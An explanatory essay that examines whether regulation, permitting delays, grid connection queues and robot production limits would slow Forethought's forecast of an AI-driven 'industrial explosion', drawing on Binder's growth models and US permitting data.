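# Would regulation and permitting limits slow Forethought's "industrial explosion"?

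## What is the industrial explosion, and what does the argument assume about regulation?

The industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating growth in physical production, which would begin once machines can build more machines without human labour. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They estimate that the world's stock of robots could double about once a year at first, and eventually every few days or weeks.

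The term "industrial explosion" is modeled on "intelligence explosion", the rapid improvement of AI that would result from AI doing AI research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the classic case, in which AI writes better AI software, which then writes even better software. An industrial explosion would apply the same kind of loop to factories, mines and power plants. Unlike software, these need land, electricity and usually permission. Permitting, the process of getting official approval to build a factory, mine, power plant or power line, can take years. A common objection to the forecast is that permitting would hold growth far below the rates that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

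### The feedback loop and its three stages

More machines are of limited use today without more people to run them, and factories can't produce people. Full automation would remove that limit, because AI and robots could do every task that production needs, including making more robots. Robots could then build factories that make robots, and the larger stock of robots could build the next factories faster. The usual measure of speed is the doubling time, which is how long the stock of robots, or of all productive equipment, takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar expect an array of machines in many factories, each making parts for other machines, to reproduce itself collectively, rather than a single robot that copies itself.

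Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. People doing manual jobs might wear cameras and microphones, and an AI system would use the recordings to advise each worker, improve factory layouts and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that this would raise physical output to about ten times today's level, based on three rough factors. First, studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good instruction might double output per worker. Second, the best-run firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Third, office workers displaced by AI might double the manual workforce. Multiplying the factors gives twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten.

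That figure is generous for heavy industry. A commenter on the copy of *the industrial explosion* posted to the forum LessWrong pointed out that metal works, chemical plants and mines mostly run day and night already, so better-instructed workers could not raise their output much. The commenter thought a tenfold gain was feasible only if industry moved to higher-value products, such as robots.

Human workers can only become so efficient, and in the second stage robots replace them, so that robots build more robots without human labour. Many of the early robots may be humanoid, because existing equipment suits the human body, and more specialised machines take over later. The third stage is nanotechnology, where very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are quicker to build than large ones, partly because they have more surface relative to their volume and can take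 in material faster. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill call this stage atomically precise manufacturing and discuss the case for weekly doubling times.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion, because cognitive work is easier to automate. It produces far more data, in documents and meeting notes, and it avoids the frictions of the physical world. Events since have fitted that order. Damon Binder reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, while his examples of what robots can now do with their grippers are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

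Forethought also expects the industrial explosion to run more slowly. It estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, the efficiency of AI algorithms every year or less, and robot technology every one to four years. One of the authors conceded on LessWrong that the computing figure was too optimistic, after a commenter read the trend as a doubling every four to five years. The software figure has held up better. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that the number of AI models a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year over the past five years. A company that has trained an AI system can also run millions of copies immediately, whereas a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make its first million.

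### How long the first doubling would take

Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology and abundant AI to control it.

The first route is to calculate how quickly existing capital produces its own value in new goods. US manufacturing in 2022 had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and produced about $2.6 trillion of value added, which is the value of its output minus what it bought from other industries. (The note has "bn" for both figures, but total US output was around $26 trillion that year and manufacturing made up roughly a tenth of it, so the figures must be in trillions.) If all of that value added took the form of new capital, manufacturing would reproduce its capital stock in about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6).

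Strictly, this is a payback time. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, growth compounds within the period, so the stock doubles in about 70 per cent of the payback time, here a year and a half. Wear lengthens the doubling time, because part of the value added has to replace old equipment.

Davidson and Hadshar make different adjustments. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, though determined companies have built very ambitious ones faster. The ratio also leaves out the human labour used to make capital, roughly half of the cost, but they think round-the-clock operation would more than make up for this. Finally, they suppose that superhuman management by AI would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from two years to between six months and one year. Their conclusion of "roughly 1 year or less" therefore depends on a judgement about how much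 better AI would run a factory, without which the first route gives about two years.

The second route is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much work, and expert AI direction might double that, making its work worth $240,000 a year. Such robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 at the time of Forethought's estimate, which takes $100,000 as typical. At that price, a robot would pay for itself in 100,000 ÷ 240,000 of a year, or five months. Prices have since fallen at the low end of the market. Binder puts the price of the child-sized G1, from the Chinese firm Unitree, at about $13,500.

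Five months is too short, for reasons Forethought itself explains. A robot's price today includes only a small yearly share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the stock of robots doubles every year, each doubling needs a new set of factories, and the robots' earnings have to cover the full factory cost in one year instead of ten. This makes the factory part of the price ten times as large. With a two-year doubling it becomes five times as large, which the robots' earnings over two years could roughly cover. Forethought does not calculate the exact break-even point, but it would be a doubling time of about 1.1 years if factory costs make up a fifth of the $100,000 price, about a year and a half if they make up half, and two years if they make up all of it. Building faster would also add costs, since a five-month doubling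 would mean putting up factories in weeks.

These corrections give a doubling time of one to two years. If half the cost of a robot is human cognitive labour, which AI would supply almost free, the doubling time halves, back to about a year or less. The authors put less weight on this argument than on the first.

The note's summary table has the robot formula upside down, as the wage divided by the cost. That fraction is a growth rate, 2.4 per year, and the doubling time is its inverse. The first route's ratio, which a footnote gives as value added divided by the value of property, plant and equipment, also needs to be inverted.

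The note also gives two different estimates of the first doubling time. The main text puts it "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade". The appendix concludes "a few years, rather than months or decades", even though it argues that real conditions would favour the short end of the range because humans would help and existing factories could switch to making robots. The difference matters because, over a decade, a one-year doubling time multiplies the stock about a thousandfold and a three-year doubling time about tenfold.

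Both routes also assume that all output is reinvested. The note does not spell this out, but one of its authors explained it in a reply on LessWrong. People now consume about 80 per cent of output and reinvest 20 per cent, and if that continued, the doublings would take five times as long. The note's estimates are therefore close to what economists call the maximum growth rate, or von Neumann's growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. Binder finds a similar figure, a doubling roughly every year, from input-output tables, which are government accounts of what every industry buys from every other industry.

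### How a year could become days or weeks

With fixed technology, the doubling time would stay the same. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to shrink, because industries tend to get better at making things with experience. An experience curve describes how far a product's cost falls as total production to date grows. If the cost of a robot halves, the same resources buy twice as many robots and the growth rate doubles. There is no good data for robots, so they collect figures from other sectors.

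| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

The rows are not fully comparable. The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy measure cumulative research spending rather than units produced, and the figure for robots comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that does not publish its raw data. The authors estimate that the stock doubles one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

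As a result, growth accelerates. Suppose the stock takes a year to double the first time, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock. Each doubling then takes about 79 per cent as long as the one before, so the total time for any number of doublings stays under five years. If the growth rate instead doubles after every five doublings, the limit is just under eight years, and if it doubles after each one, the limit is two years. Physical limits would end the process long before the doubling time reached zero.

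To find those limits, the authors estimate how many robots the Earth could power. Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and five per cent of that could run 10¹⁴ humanoid robots at 100 watts each, the power a human body uses. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025, which leaves room for a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. If the cost halves every five doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to about six days. It would fall to about nine hours if the cost halves every three doublings, but only to about six weeks if halving takes ten, the slow end of the range for chemicals and energy. The authors acknowledge that factories, machines and infrastructure may get cheaper more slowly with each doubling than robots do, and that any of them could hold back the rest.

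Davidson and Hadshar use the growth of biological populations to set an upper bound on the speed of an industrial explosion, which they put at a doubling time of "days or weeks". Some bacteria double in hours but are too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. When a commenter objected that evolution need not have found the fastest design, one of the authors agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term and added that the true limit could also be slower, since a fruit fly cannot build a factory.

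Forethought argues that raw materials will probably not stop the industrial explosion, because resource shortages have never capped economic growth. People have found substitutes, used less or improved mining. A commenter replied that this record covers only four or five tenfold increases in output since the start of agriculture. It makes a shortage during the next tenfold increase unlikely, but is much weaker evidence about the next three. The record also concerns scarcity, where rising prices pay for new mines and substitutes, and a refused permit does not respond to prices in the same way.

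### What the authors leave to human choice

The word "regulation" appears once in the body of the note. Davidson and Hadshar write that AI-directed human labour could spread quickly in principle, but that in practice this will depend on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors". This refers to the first stage, which can begin in existing workplaces. The second stage requires many new factories, mines and power plants. For that stage, they say only that people may choose not to automate physical labour fully, and that economic incentives would lead to full automation "absent human bottlenecks". A footnote adds that no stage is inevitable, because people may decide against expanding beyond a certain point. When discussing the maximum speed, they acknowledge that human bottlenecks might slow things down. They call the whole work a rough research note and have limited confidence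 in its methods and conclusions.

The replies on LessWrong are more direct. A commenter had argued that a new mine takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a finding that it is feasible, and then over four years for planning, permits and construction. One of the authors asked how much of this was red tape, and wrote, "This post assumes no human bottlenecks to simplify". In another thread, an author wrote that the argument was only about whether explosive growth is feasible, not whether it would be good.

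The doubling times are therefore estimates of what machines could do if people allowed it, not forecasts of what will happen under existing law. Critics have said the same of Binder's analyses, although Binder does address regulation and expects it to slow deployment. After Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder for Forethought's podcast (*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, 2026), the person who reposted the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

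The calculations largely leave out the time needed to get permits. The ratio of value added to capital describes factories that already have approved sites and a power supply, so it excludes the years their owners spent waiting for approval. The payback calculation includes the cost of a new factory and the time needed to build it, but not the time needed to get permission. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars offer some support for the argument, since their numbers doubled about every two years under ordinary regulation. However, those industries started small and could use power grids, ports and mines that already existed.

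Even if the robots work and are cheap, and their owners want to reinvest everything, a sceptic can still doubt the forecast. Every doubling of physical industry needs new sites, mines and power plants, and each of these needs the consent of people who gain nothing from haste. Some obstacles would be one-off delays, which only postpone the start of growth. A long fight over whether to license humanoid robots at all might be one. Others would be recurring delays, which add waiting time to every round of expansion. If each new factory has to wait three years for approval to connect to the electricity network, robots that could build it in three months do little to shorten the round. An obstacle may also be a cap, a rule or shortage that limits how much anyone can add each year, whatever the demand. An industrial explosion would supply more labour and intelligence, but these do not by themselves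 remove obstacles that come from a legal right to refuse.

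## What can a delay or a higher cost do to growth that compounds?

A three-year wait delays an industrial explosion by three years if it happens once, but by 27 years if it happens at each of nine doublings. An obstacle's effect on compounding growth therefore depends on where it falls in the process as well as how long it lasts. Obstacles can be one-off delays, recurring delays, caps or proportional slowdowns. A proportional slowdown makes every step take longer by the same factor, as would happen if a safety rule made all robots work at half speed.

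### A worked example

Suppose the stock of robots takes a year to double at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. Both numbers are in line with *The Industrial Explosion*, except that here the doubling time falls in steps to keep the arithmetic simple. The first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the last three nine months. After 5.25 years the stock is 512 times its original size. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the table shows how long the same growth takes with each kind of obstacle.

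| Obstacle | Years to grow 512-fold |
|---|---|
| None | 5.25 |
| One-off delay of two years | 7.25 |
| Proportional slowdown to half speed | 10.5 |
| Recurring delay of one year per doubling | 14.25 |
| Cap: each year's additions can't exceed the starting stock | 511 |

The one-off delay makes everything happen two years later, at the same speed. It could still matter a great deal between rivals, because by the time an undelayed country had grown 512-fold, the delayed one would have grown only about elevenfold.

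Working at half speed doubles the total time, but growth still accelerates. The last doubling takes six months instead of three.

The recurring one-year delay slows growth more as the machines improve. It lengthens the first doubling from one year to two, and the ninth from three months to fifteen. While the delay remains, no doubling can take less than a year, however good the robots become, which rules out doubling times of days or weeks.

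A fixed cap on how much can be added each year stops the compounding. The first doubling takes a year, the second two years, and the ninth 256 years. If the cap is ten times higher, it starts to bind after the third doubling, and all nine doublings still take about 53 years. Real caps often rise over time, and the industry then eventually grows only as fast as its cap. If a grid company can connect 10 per cent more new capacity each year than the year before, the factories that depend on it will end up growing at about 10 per cent a year.

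### Applying early

The 14.25-year figure assumes that nobody can apply for the next factory until the last one is running. If approvals take a year and owners can apply a year ahead, they wait while earlier factories are being built. Only the first round of factories is then delayed, and the total falls to 6.25 years. A recurring delay therefore slows growth only where owners can't seek approvals early or in parallel.

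Applying early gets harder as growth speeds up. If the stock doubles every three months, a one-year wait means applying four doublings ahead, for sites that would hold 15 times the existing stock. A three-year wait means applying 12 doublings ahead, for about 4,000 times the existing stock. An office that can decide only a fixed number of cases a year would cap growth as well as delay it. Some approvals also depend on earlier ones. For example, a power line needs a route to a plant whose site may still be in dispute. And if regulators require a final design, an application filed years ahead may describe a factory that nobody wants to build by the time it is approved.

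### Binder's model of the maximum growth rate

The worked example assumes the one-year starting point. The most detailed support for it comes from Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In his essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he calculates how fast an economy could reproduce its own equipment if robots and AI did all the work and production methods stayed the same. His estimate is not fully independent of Forethought's. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's project, for suggesting the comparison of capital with value added.

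Binder starts from the 2017 US input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity and other inputs each of about 400 industries buys per dollar of output. Companion accounts show what buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out. He adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry relies on, which raises the total capital stock from $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

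Everything the economy makes then has to go somewhere. If *x* is the list of all industries' outputs, the balance is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B*(d*x*/d*t*) + *c*

where *Ax* is the materials that industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, *B*(d*x*/d*t*) is new equipment for expansion, and *c* is what people consume. To find the maximum growth rate, Binder sets consumption to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate *g*. The balance becomes

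(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. Only one mix of industries satisfies this equation with positive output everywhere, and its *g* is the fastest growth that the economy can sustain. With a single product the calculation is simple division. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of wear, and needs 80 cents of equipment. The surplus is 50 cents, so the economy can grow at a rate of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.62 a year.

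From the real tables, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.61 a year if factories keep their present hours, which means doubling every 1.1 years (0.69 ÷ 0.61). Running every plant day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance, raises the rate to 0.85. Coarser data for 18 rich countries give similar results. The average doubling time is 1.3 years, and the slowest is Germany's at 1.8, excluding Britain and Ireland, which Binder leaves out because of problems in their data.

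The result is so much faster than present growth because today's economy spends most of its output on consumption and most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. The fastest-growing economy would also make different things. Construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Robots would make up only 1.4 per cent. This change in output matters for the regulatory objection because building sites and smelters need far more official approval than most services do.

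### Higher costs

Binder accounts for the cost of robots and computers by adding them as two more industries. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees and that a $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, does the work of 130. Including these costs lowers the round-the-clock growth rate from 0.85 to 0.79. He then varies one cost or delay at a time.

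| Change from the base case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Mines and wells need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Mines and wells need ten times as much equipment | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar panels with four hours of batteries replace fossil fuels | 0.45 | 1.5 |
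| Equipment takes 0.1 years to enter service, buildings 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.1 |
| Equipment takes 0.1 years to enter service, buildings 2 | 0.48 | 1.4 |

Binder wrote in a later article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. By his own figures, the rate would fall by about two-fifths. Growth would still be extremely fast, but the effect is larger than his summary suggests.

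Oil and gas account for most of the slowdown from costlier extraction. Making the economy four times larger would largely exhaust the world's oil, and although coal could replace it, that would do terrible damage to the climate. The electric alternatives in the table use projected 2030 prices and assume four hours of battery storage. That is not enough to supply a grid through the night, so a mainly solar-powered economy would need more storage and would grow more slowly than the table shows.

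Metals matter less at first. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, and mines for iron and other ores about one and a half times as much. Together these increases lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Copper becomes harder to mine later. A tenfold larger economy would push miners to ore with about 0.15 per cent copper, compared with 0.5 per cent today. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper atoms are bound inside ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract them rises at least a hundredfold. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and the ocean floor holds large deposits of nickel and copper. The obstacle to mining those deposits is regulatory, since as of 2025 the International Seabed Authority had not finished its rules. Tenfold growth is little more than three doublings, so these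 estimates are not a reliable guide to the 512-fold growth in the worked example.

### Longer waits

Binder's treatment of construction time comes closest to the question of permits. Suppose a building enters service τ years after its builders commit the materials. In an economy growing at rate *g*, output rises by a factor of *e*^(*g*τ) over those years, and the building has to serve that larger output, so he multiplies the equipment needed for expansion by the same factor. Because *g* now appears on both sides of the equation, he starts with a guess and recalculates until the value settles. The relevant lag is about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually. The two-year building lag in the table therefore describes projects that take about four years.

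With a single product, and ignoring wear, the formula reduces to *g* = *a* × *e*^(−*g*τ), where *a* is the growth rate without any lag. This gives a rough idea of how permits could affect growth. Waiting for a permit ties up little except land, because nobody has bought the steel yet, and an owner who can apply ahead of time loses almost nothing. If owners can't apply until they have the resources to build, the wait works like a construction lag. A three-year wait for all equipment would cut Binder's growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.31 a year, a doubling every 2.2 years. The worked example slows growth more because it makes the whole economy pause between rounds, whereas in Binder's model new projects start all the time and their waits overlap.

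The same formula shows that waiting reduces the gain from better technology. Machines that were ten times as productive would double in about a month with no lag, but would still need about 11 months with a three-year wait. Waiting alone could hardly bring growth down to familiar rates, because every project would have to wait about a century to hold this economy to 3 per cent a year. A sceptic who expects ordinary growth after full automation therefore has to rely on caps, outright refusals, or people choosing to consume most of the output.

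### Consumption and the last human tasks

Higher consumption slows growth proportionally. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods to people. The first part of the series also calculates a doubling time of 1.2 years with round-the-clock work, assuming that extraction needs twice as much equipment and that lags average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Adding a standard economic model of saving, in which people weigh consumption now against consumption later, lengthens this to 2.2 years.

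Some tasks may be hard to automate. If humans still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. If he is wrong, the shortage would arrive in less than four years in the worked example. The argument also depends on workers being free to move into the jobs that still need people. Where the law requires a planning officer or a judge to make a decision, having more former factory workers available does not lead to more decisions unless the government appoints and trains more officials.

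### Starting from today's economy

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few foundries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift to that mix with 71 industries, without letting consumption fall below its present level. He measures progress by the output of utilities, since everything needs energy and power plants are slow and expensive to add.

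If all equipment ran day and night and entered service immediately, energy output would double after 2.4 years, quadruple after 3.8 and reach eight times its present level after 4.9. Machinery and metals would double within months. If half of output were reinvested and equipment took half a year to enter service, the first doubling of energy output would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years, so an annual doubling would not begin as soon as full automation arrived.

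Delays slow growth more during this transition than in the mature economy. With half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 2.6 years without a construction lag, 4.3 with a lag of half a year and 5.8 with a lag of one year. Each year of lag adds about three years because new power plants need machinery, which needs metal, which needs mines, and the lag applies at every step. Binder finds that the relationship is roughly linear. If it stayed linear, a three-year lag would put the first doubling about 12 years away, although that is well outside the range he tested. He writes that it is hard to see much longer timelines "without postulating very long construction lags or very low savings rates", but lags would be very long if the regulatory objection is right.

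A small start is much less of an obstacle. In a simpler version of the model, investors divert part of the economy's output each year to a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they divert 13 per cent, and in about twelve if they divert only 0.1 per cent. Cutting funding 130-fold therefore causes a one-off delay of about seven years, provided that the sector can expand freely once it exists. Rules that only restrict early investment would slow growth far less than rules that limit later expansion.

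### The energy cost of solar panels

Another objection is that physics limits how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself, because its panels must supply the energy to make new panels. Engineers call the time a panel takes to collect as much energy as it took to make its energy payback time. If the payback time were one year and all the energy went into making panels, the stock of panels would double in about eight months. If half the energy had to run robots, mines and smelters, it would double in about 17 months.

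A payback time of about a year is consistent with a first doubling of one to two years. Binder's solar estimate already covers the energy used in making panels, because the tables record the electricity that manufacturers and their suppliers buy. The payback time is a much stronger objection to doubling times of days or weeks. The reply is that it is a feature of current panels, not a physical limit, and that fusion power might make solar panels unnecessary. Duckweed, a small floating plant that lives on sunlight, can double in a day or two. This shows that fast solar-powered growth is possible, but duckweed doesn't have to produce steel or computer chips, so it is weak evidence about how quickly an industrial economy could grow.

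### Possibility and likelihood

When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview, he objected that Binder's analyses show what is possible but not what is likely. That is fair as a description of the model, which assumes full automation and a planner who directs every investment towards growth. Nobody in the model can refuse a site. Yet the notes to Moorhouse's interview describe the result as roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The calculations support "conservative assumptions" better than "heavy regulation", because they include construction lags but no caps or refusals. When Binder later estimated how fast an economy run by AI could build, he removed regulatory time.

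Binder concedes much of this. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that this "may be right". In his later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that people may choose not to allow explosive growth. He does not estimate how much regulations would slow that growth. He argues that they would not stop it because states compete with each other, but this is a political argument that the input-output tables cannot test.

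## How much do permits, power supply and robot hardware slow building today?

Builders today wait from a few months to about five years, depending on what they build and where. In US records, which are the most detailed, the longest typical wait is for a connection to the electricity grid, not for an environmental review.

### Environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they commit to it. Energy projects often fall under the law because they cross federal land or take federal grants or loans. Routine actions get a categorical exclusion, which takes days or weeks. The law limits an environmental assessment to one year and the fullest review, an environmental impact statement, to two years, or three for exceptionally complex cases.

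Full environmental impact statements are slow, but agencies now finish them faster. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), from the White House office that oversees NEPA, gives a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Of the 1,903 statements finished between 2010 and 2024, 118 took a year or less and 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The count excludes reviews that ended in withdrawal, so it doesn't show how many projects were abandoned while waiting.

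Most federal decisions don't need a full environmental impact statement. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, written for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, Zapatka and Landau (2026) found that 91 per cent of about 32,000 energy-related reviews were categorical exclusions. About 95 per cent of US solar capacity is on private land, where NEPA mostly doesn't apply. However, the 91 per cent figure counts every decision equally, whatever the project's size. Larger solar projects were more likely to get a longer review, and an industrial explosion would need many large projects.

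People who study permitting disagree about how much these reviews matter. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends regulation, argues that they are rarely the main cause of delay. Zapatka and Landau also point to finance, agency staffing, supply chains and local acceptance. The free-market Reason Foundation, in its *Comments to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2025), calls multi-year permitting delays the status quo for any energy project. As a description of federal environmental review, that is hard to reconcile with the 91 per cent figure.

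For projects that need a full statement, the delay recurs because each new site needs its own review. Agencies can make part of the delay one-off by studying the general effects of a kind of project once, in what NEPA calls a programmatic review, and then limiting each later review to its own site. Zapatka and Landau found that these later reviews were faster than ordinary ones, although their comparison leaves out the time spent on the programmatic review. Only about 12 per cent of the longer reviews for low-carbon energy used either the programmatic or the site-specific method.

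The US government has changed its permitting rules twice since the start of 2025. An interim rule in February 2025 withdrew the government-wide regulations for environmental reviews, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Each agency now follows its own procedures instead, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a much broader permitting law. It sets a two-year target for major reviews and restricts the grounds for revoking a permit, according to Gardner's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting bill into law* (2026). It also cuts the deadline for lawsuits from five years to 150 days and lets only people who took part in the public comment process sue, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue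 over energy projects* (2026).

Jason Grumet heads the American Clean Power Association, which represents an industry that supported the new permitting law. He expects permits for major projects to take two to three years instead of six to eight. Federal agencies still have to put the law into effect (Geman 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). Congress had already set a two-year deadline in 2023, and 59 per cent of the environmental impact statements finished in 2024 had taken longer, though many of those reviews began before the deadline existed. The new law's limit on lawsuits may matter more, since investors would know within months whether a project faced a challenge. Even if Grumet is right, a stock of robots that doubled every year would double two or three times while one project waited for its permits.

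### Local opposition

Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 US data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks such disputes. Projects blocked or delayed in all of 2025 were worth $156 billion (The Online Citizen, *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects*, 2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

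These totals combine cancelled projects with postponed ones, which affect growth very differently. A county's refusal of a data centre causes a one-off delay if the developer finds a site in the next county, but if most counties refuse, developers can build only as much as the remaining few allow. Opponents are now active in 49 states, so moving elsewhere is getting harder.

The trend in resistance matters more for an industrial explosion than the total, because resistance has grown along with construction and a much larger building programme could provoke much more of it. The new permitting law mainly changes federal approvals, so it does little about a county that refuses to rezone farmland. But it may remove one grievance by requiring large data centres to pay more of the cost of grid improvements. A resident quoted by Fortune complained that utility customers pay for these improvements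 instead of developers.

### Electricity

Before a new US power plant can connect to the grid, it must wait while the grid operator studies its effect on the network and any upgrades needed. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, reports that the median time in the connection queue was 60 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005. The wait may now be getting shorter. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by the queue-tracking company Interconnection.fyi, reports a median of 4.8 years for projects that began operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years.

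This delay recurs with every plant, and developers can't easily avoid it by applying early, because early and speculative applications already crowd the queue. *Queued Up* (2025), an annual study by Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, found that only 13 per cent of the capacity developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024, and that developers had withdrawn 77 per cent. If generating capacity had to double every year and each plant waited 4.8 years, the queue would have to hold requests for about 27 times the existing capacity.

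Developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts of connection requests from the queues in 2025. Berkeley Lab thinks new rules and market conditions may both have contributed, according to the American Public Power Association. Interconnection.fyi counts another 245 gigawatts withdrawn in the first half of 2026. Over the same six months, the gas capacity waiting for a connection rose from 247 to 305 gigawatts, so developers still want to build plenty of power plants.

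Part of the wait for a grid connection is procedural. Connection studies and agreements took 33 months on average in 2010 and 56 months in 2023, according to a Berkeley Lab study reported in PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues*. Texas connects plants faster, partly because federal connection procedures do not apply to its main grid. Where the network has no room for more power, no more can be added until someone builds new lines. The December law gives federal officials more authority to approve large transmission projects.

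A factory or data centre with its own power plant could avoid much of the queue, and the new law allows data centres to meet their added demand this way. The owner would still need fuel or land, and equipment that other builders also want.

China builds some kinds of power plant much faster than the United States. When he signed the law, Trump said that China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years and the United States only one. Even at that rate, China opens fewer than three nuclear plants a year, far too few to double its power supply annually.

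### Factories

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is the usual example of how quickly a large factory can be built. Binder gives its construction time as 168 days. Denain and Rivière (2026) count eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. The longer figure is the better guide, because a finished building still needs machinery, testing and trained workers. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint, although ten to twelve is more common. In most Western countries, a comparable plant takes two years or more.

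These figures cover construction and exclude any time spent on permits before groundbreaking, so slow approvals at that stage can't explain why construction takes so much longer in the West. If a US plant needed a full environmental impact statement before a two-year build, and the statement took the 2024 median time, the project would take more than four years in total. A factory on private land without federal money may not need one.

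Owners can save time by converting an existing plant. Ford's factory in Louisville switched from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. But the number of car plants is limited, so conversion would speed up the first rounds of expansion more than the later ones.

Construction time is a recurring but fairly mild delay. In the simplified version of Binder's growth formula, stretching all construction from eight months to two years would lengthen the doubling time from about 1.1 to 1.4 years.

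### Robot production

Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They look at current trends and past surges in demand for other goods, then work out which factories and parts would run short.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
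| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time across the five types is about three years, but the rates vary widely. Production of humanoids is growing fast from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Robot arms, which already do useful factory work, have the slowest growth. None of these rates is good evidence of demand for a robot that could replace a human worker.

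Past emergencies are a better guide to how fast production can grow when demand surges. When the United States entered the Second World War, its fighter plane production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold. In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar surge would cut the doubling time for established types of robot to 10 to 16 months. The first doubling in Forethought's forecast is therefore not much faster than human industry has managed under pressure. But wartime governments used their authority to redirect whole industries, so these cases show how fast production can grow when the state is trying to speed it up. Some delays also remained despite the money spent. The US synthetic rubber industry, for example, took four years to grow from almost nothing.

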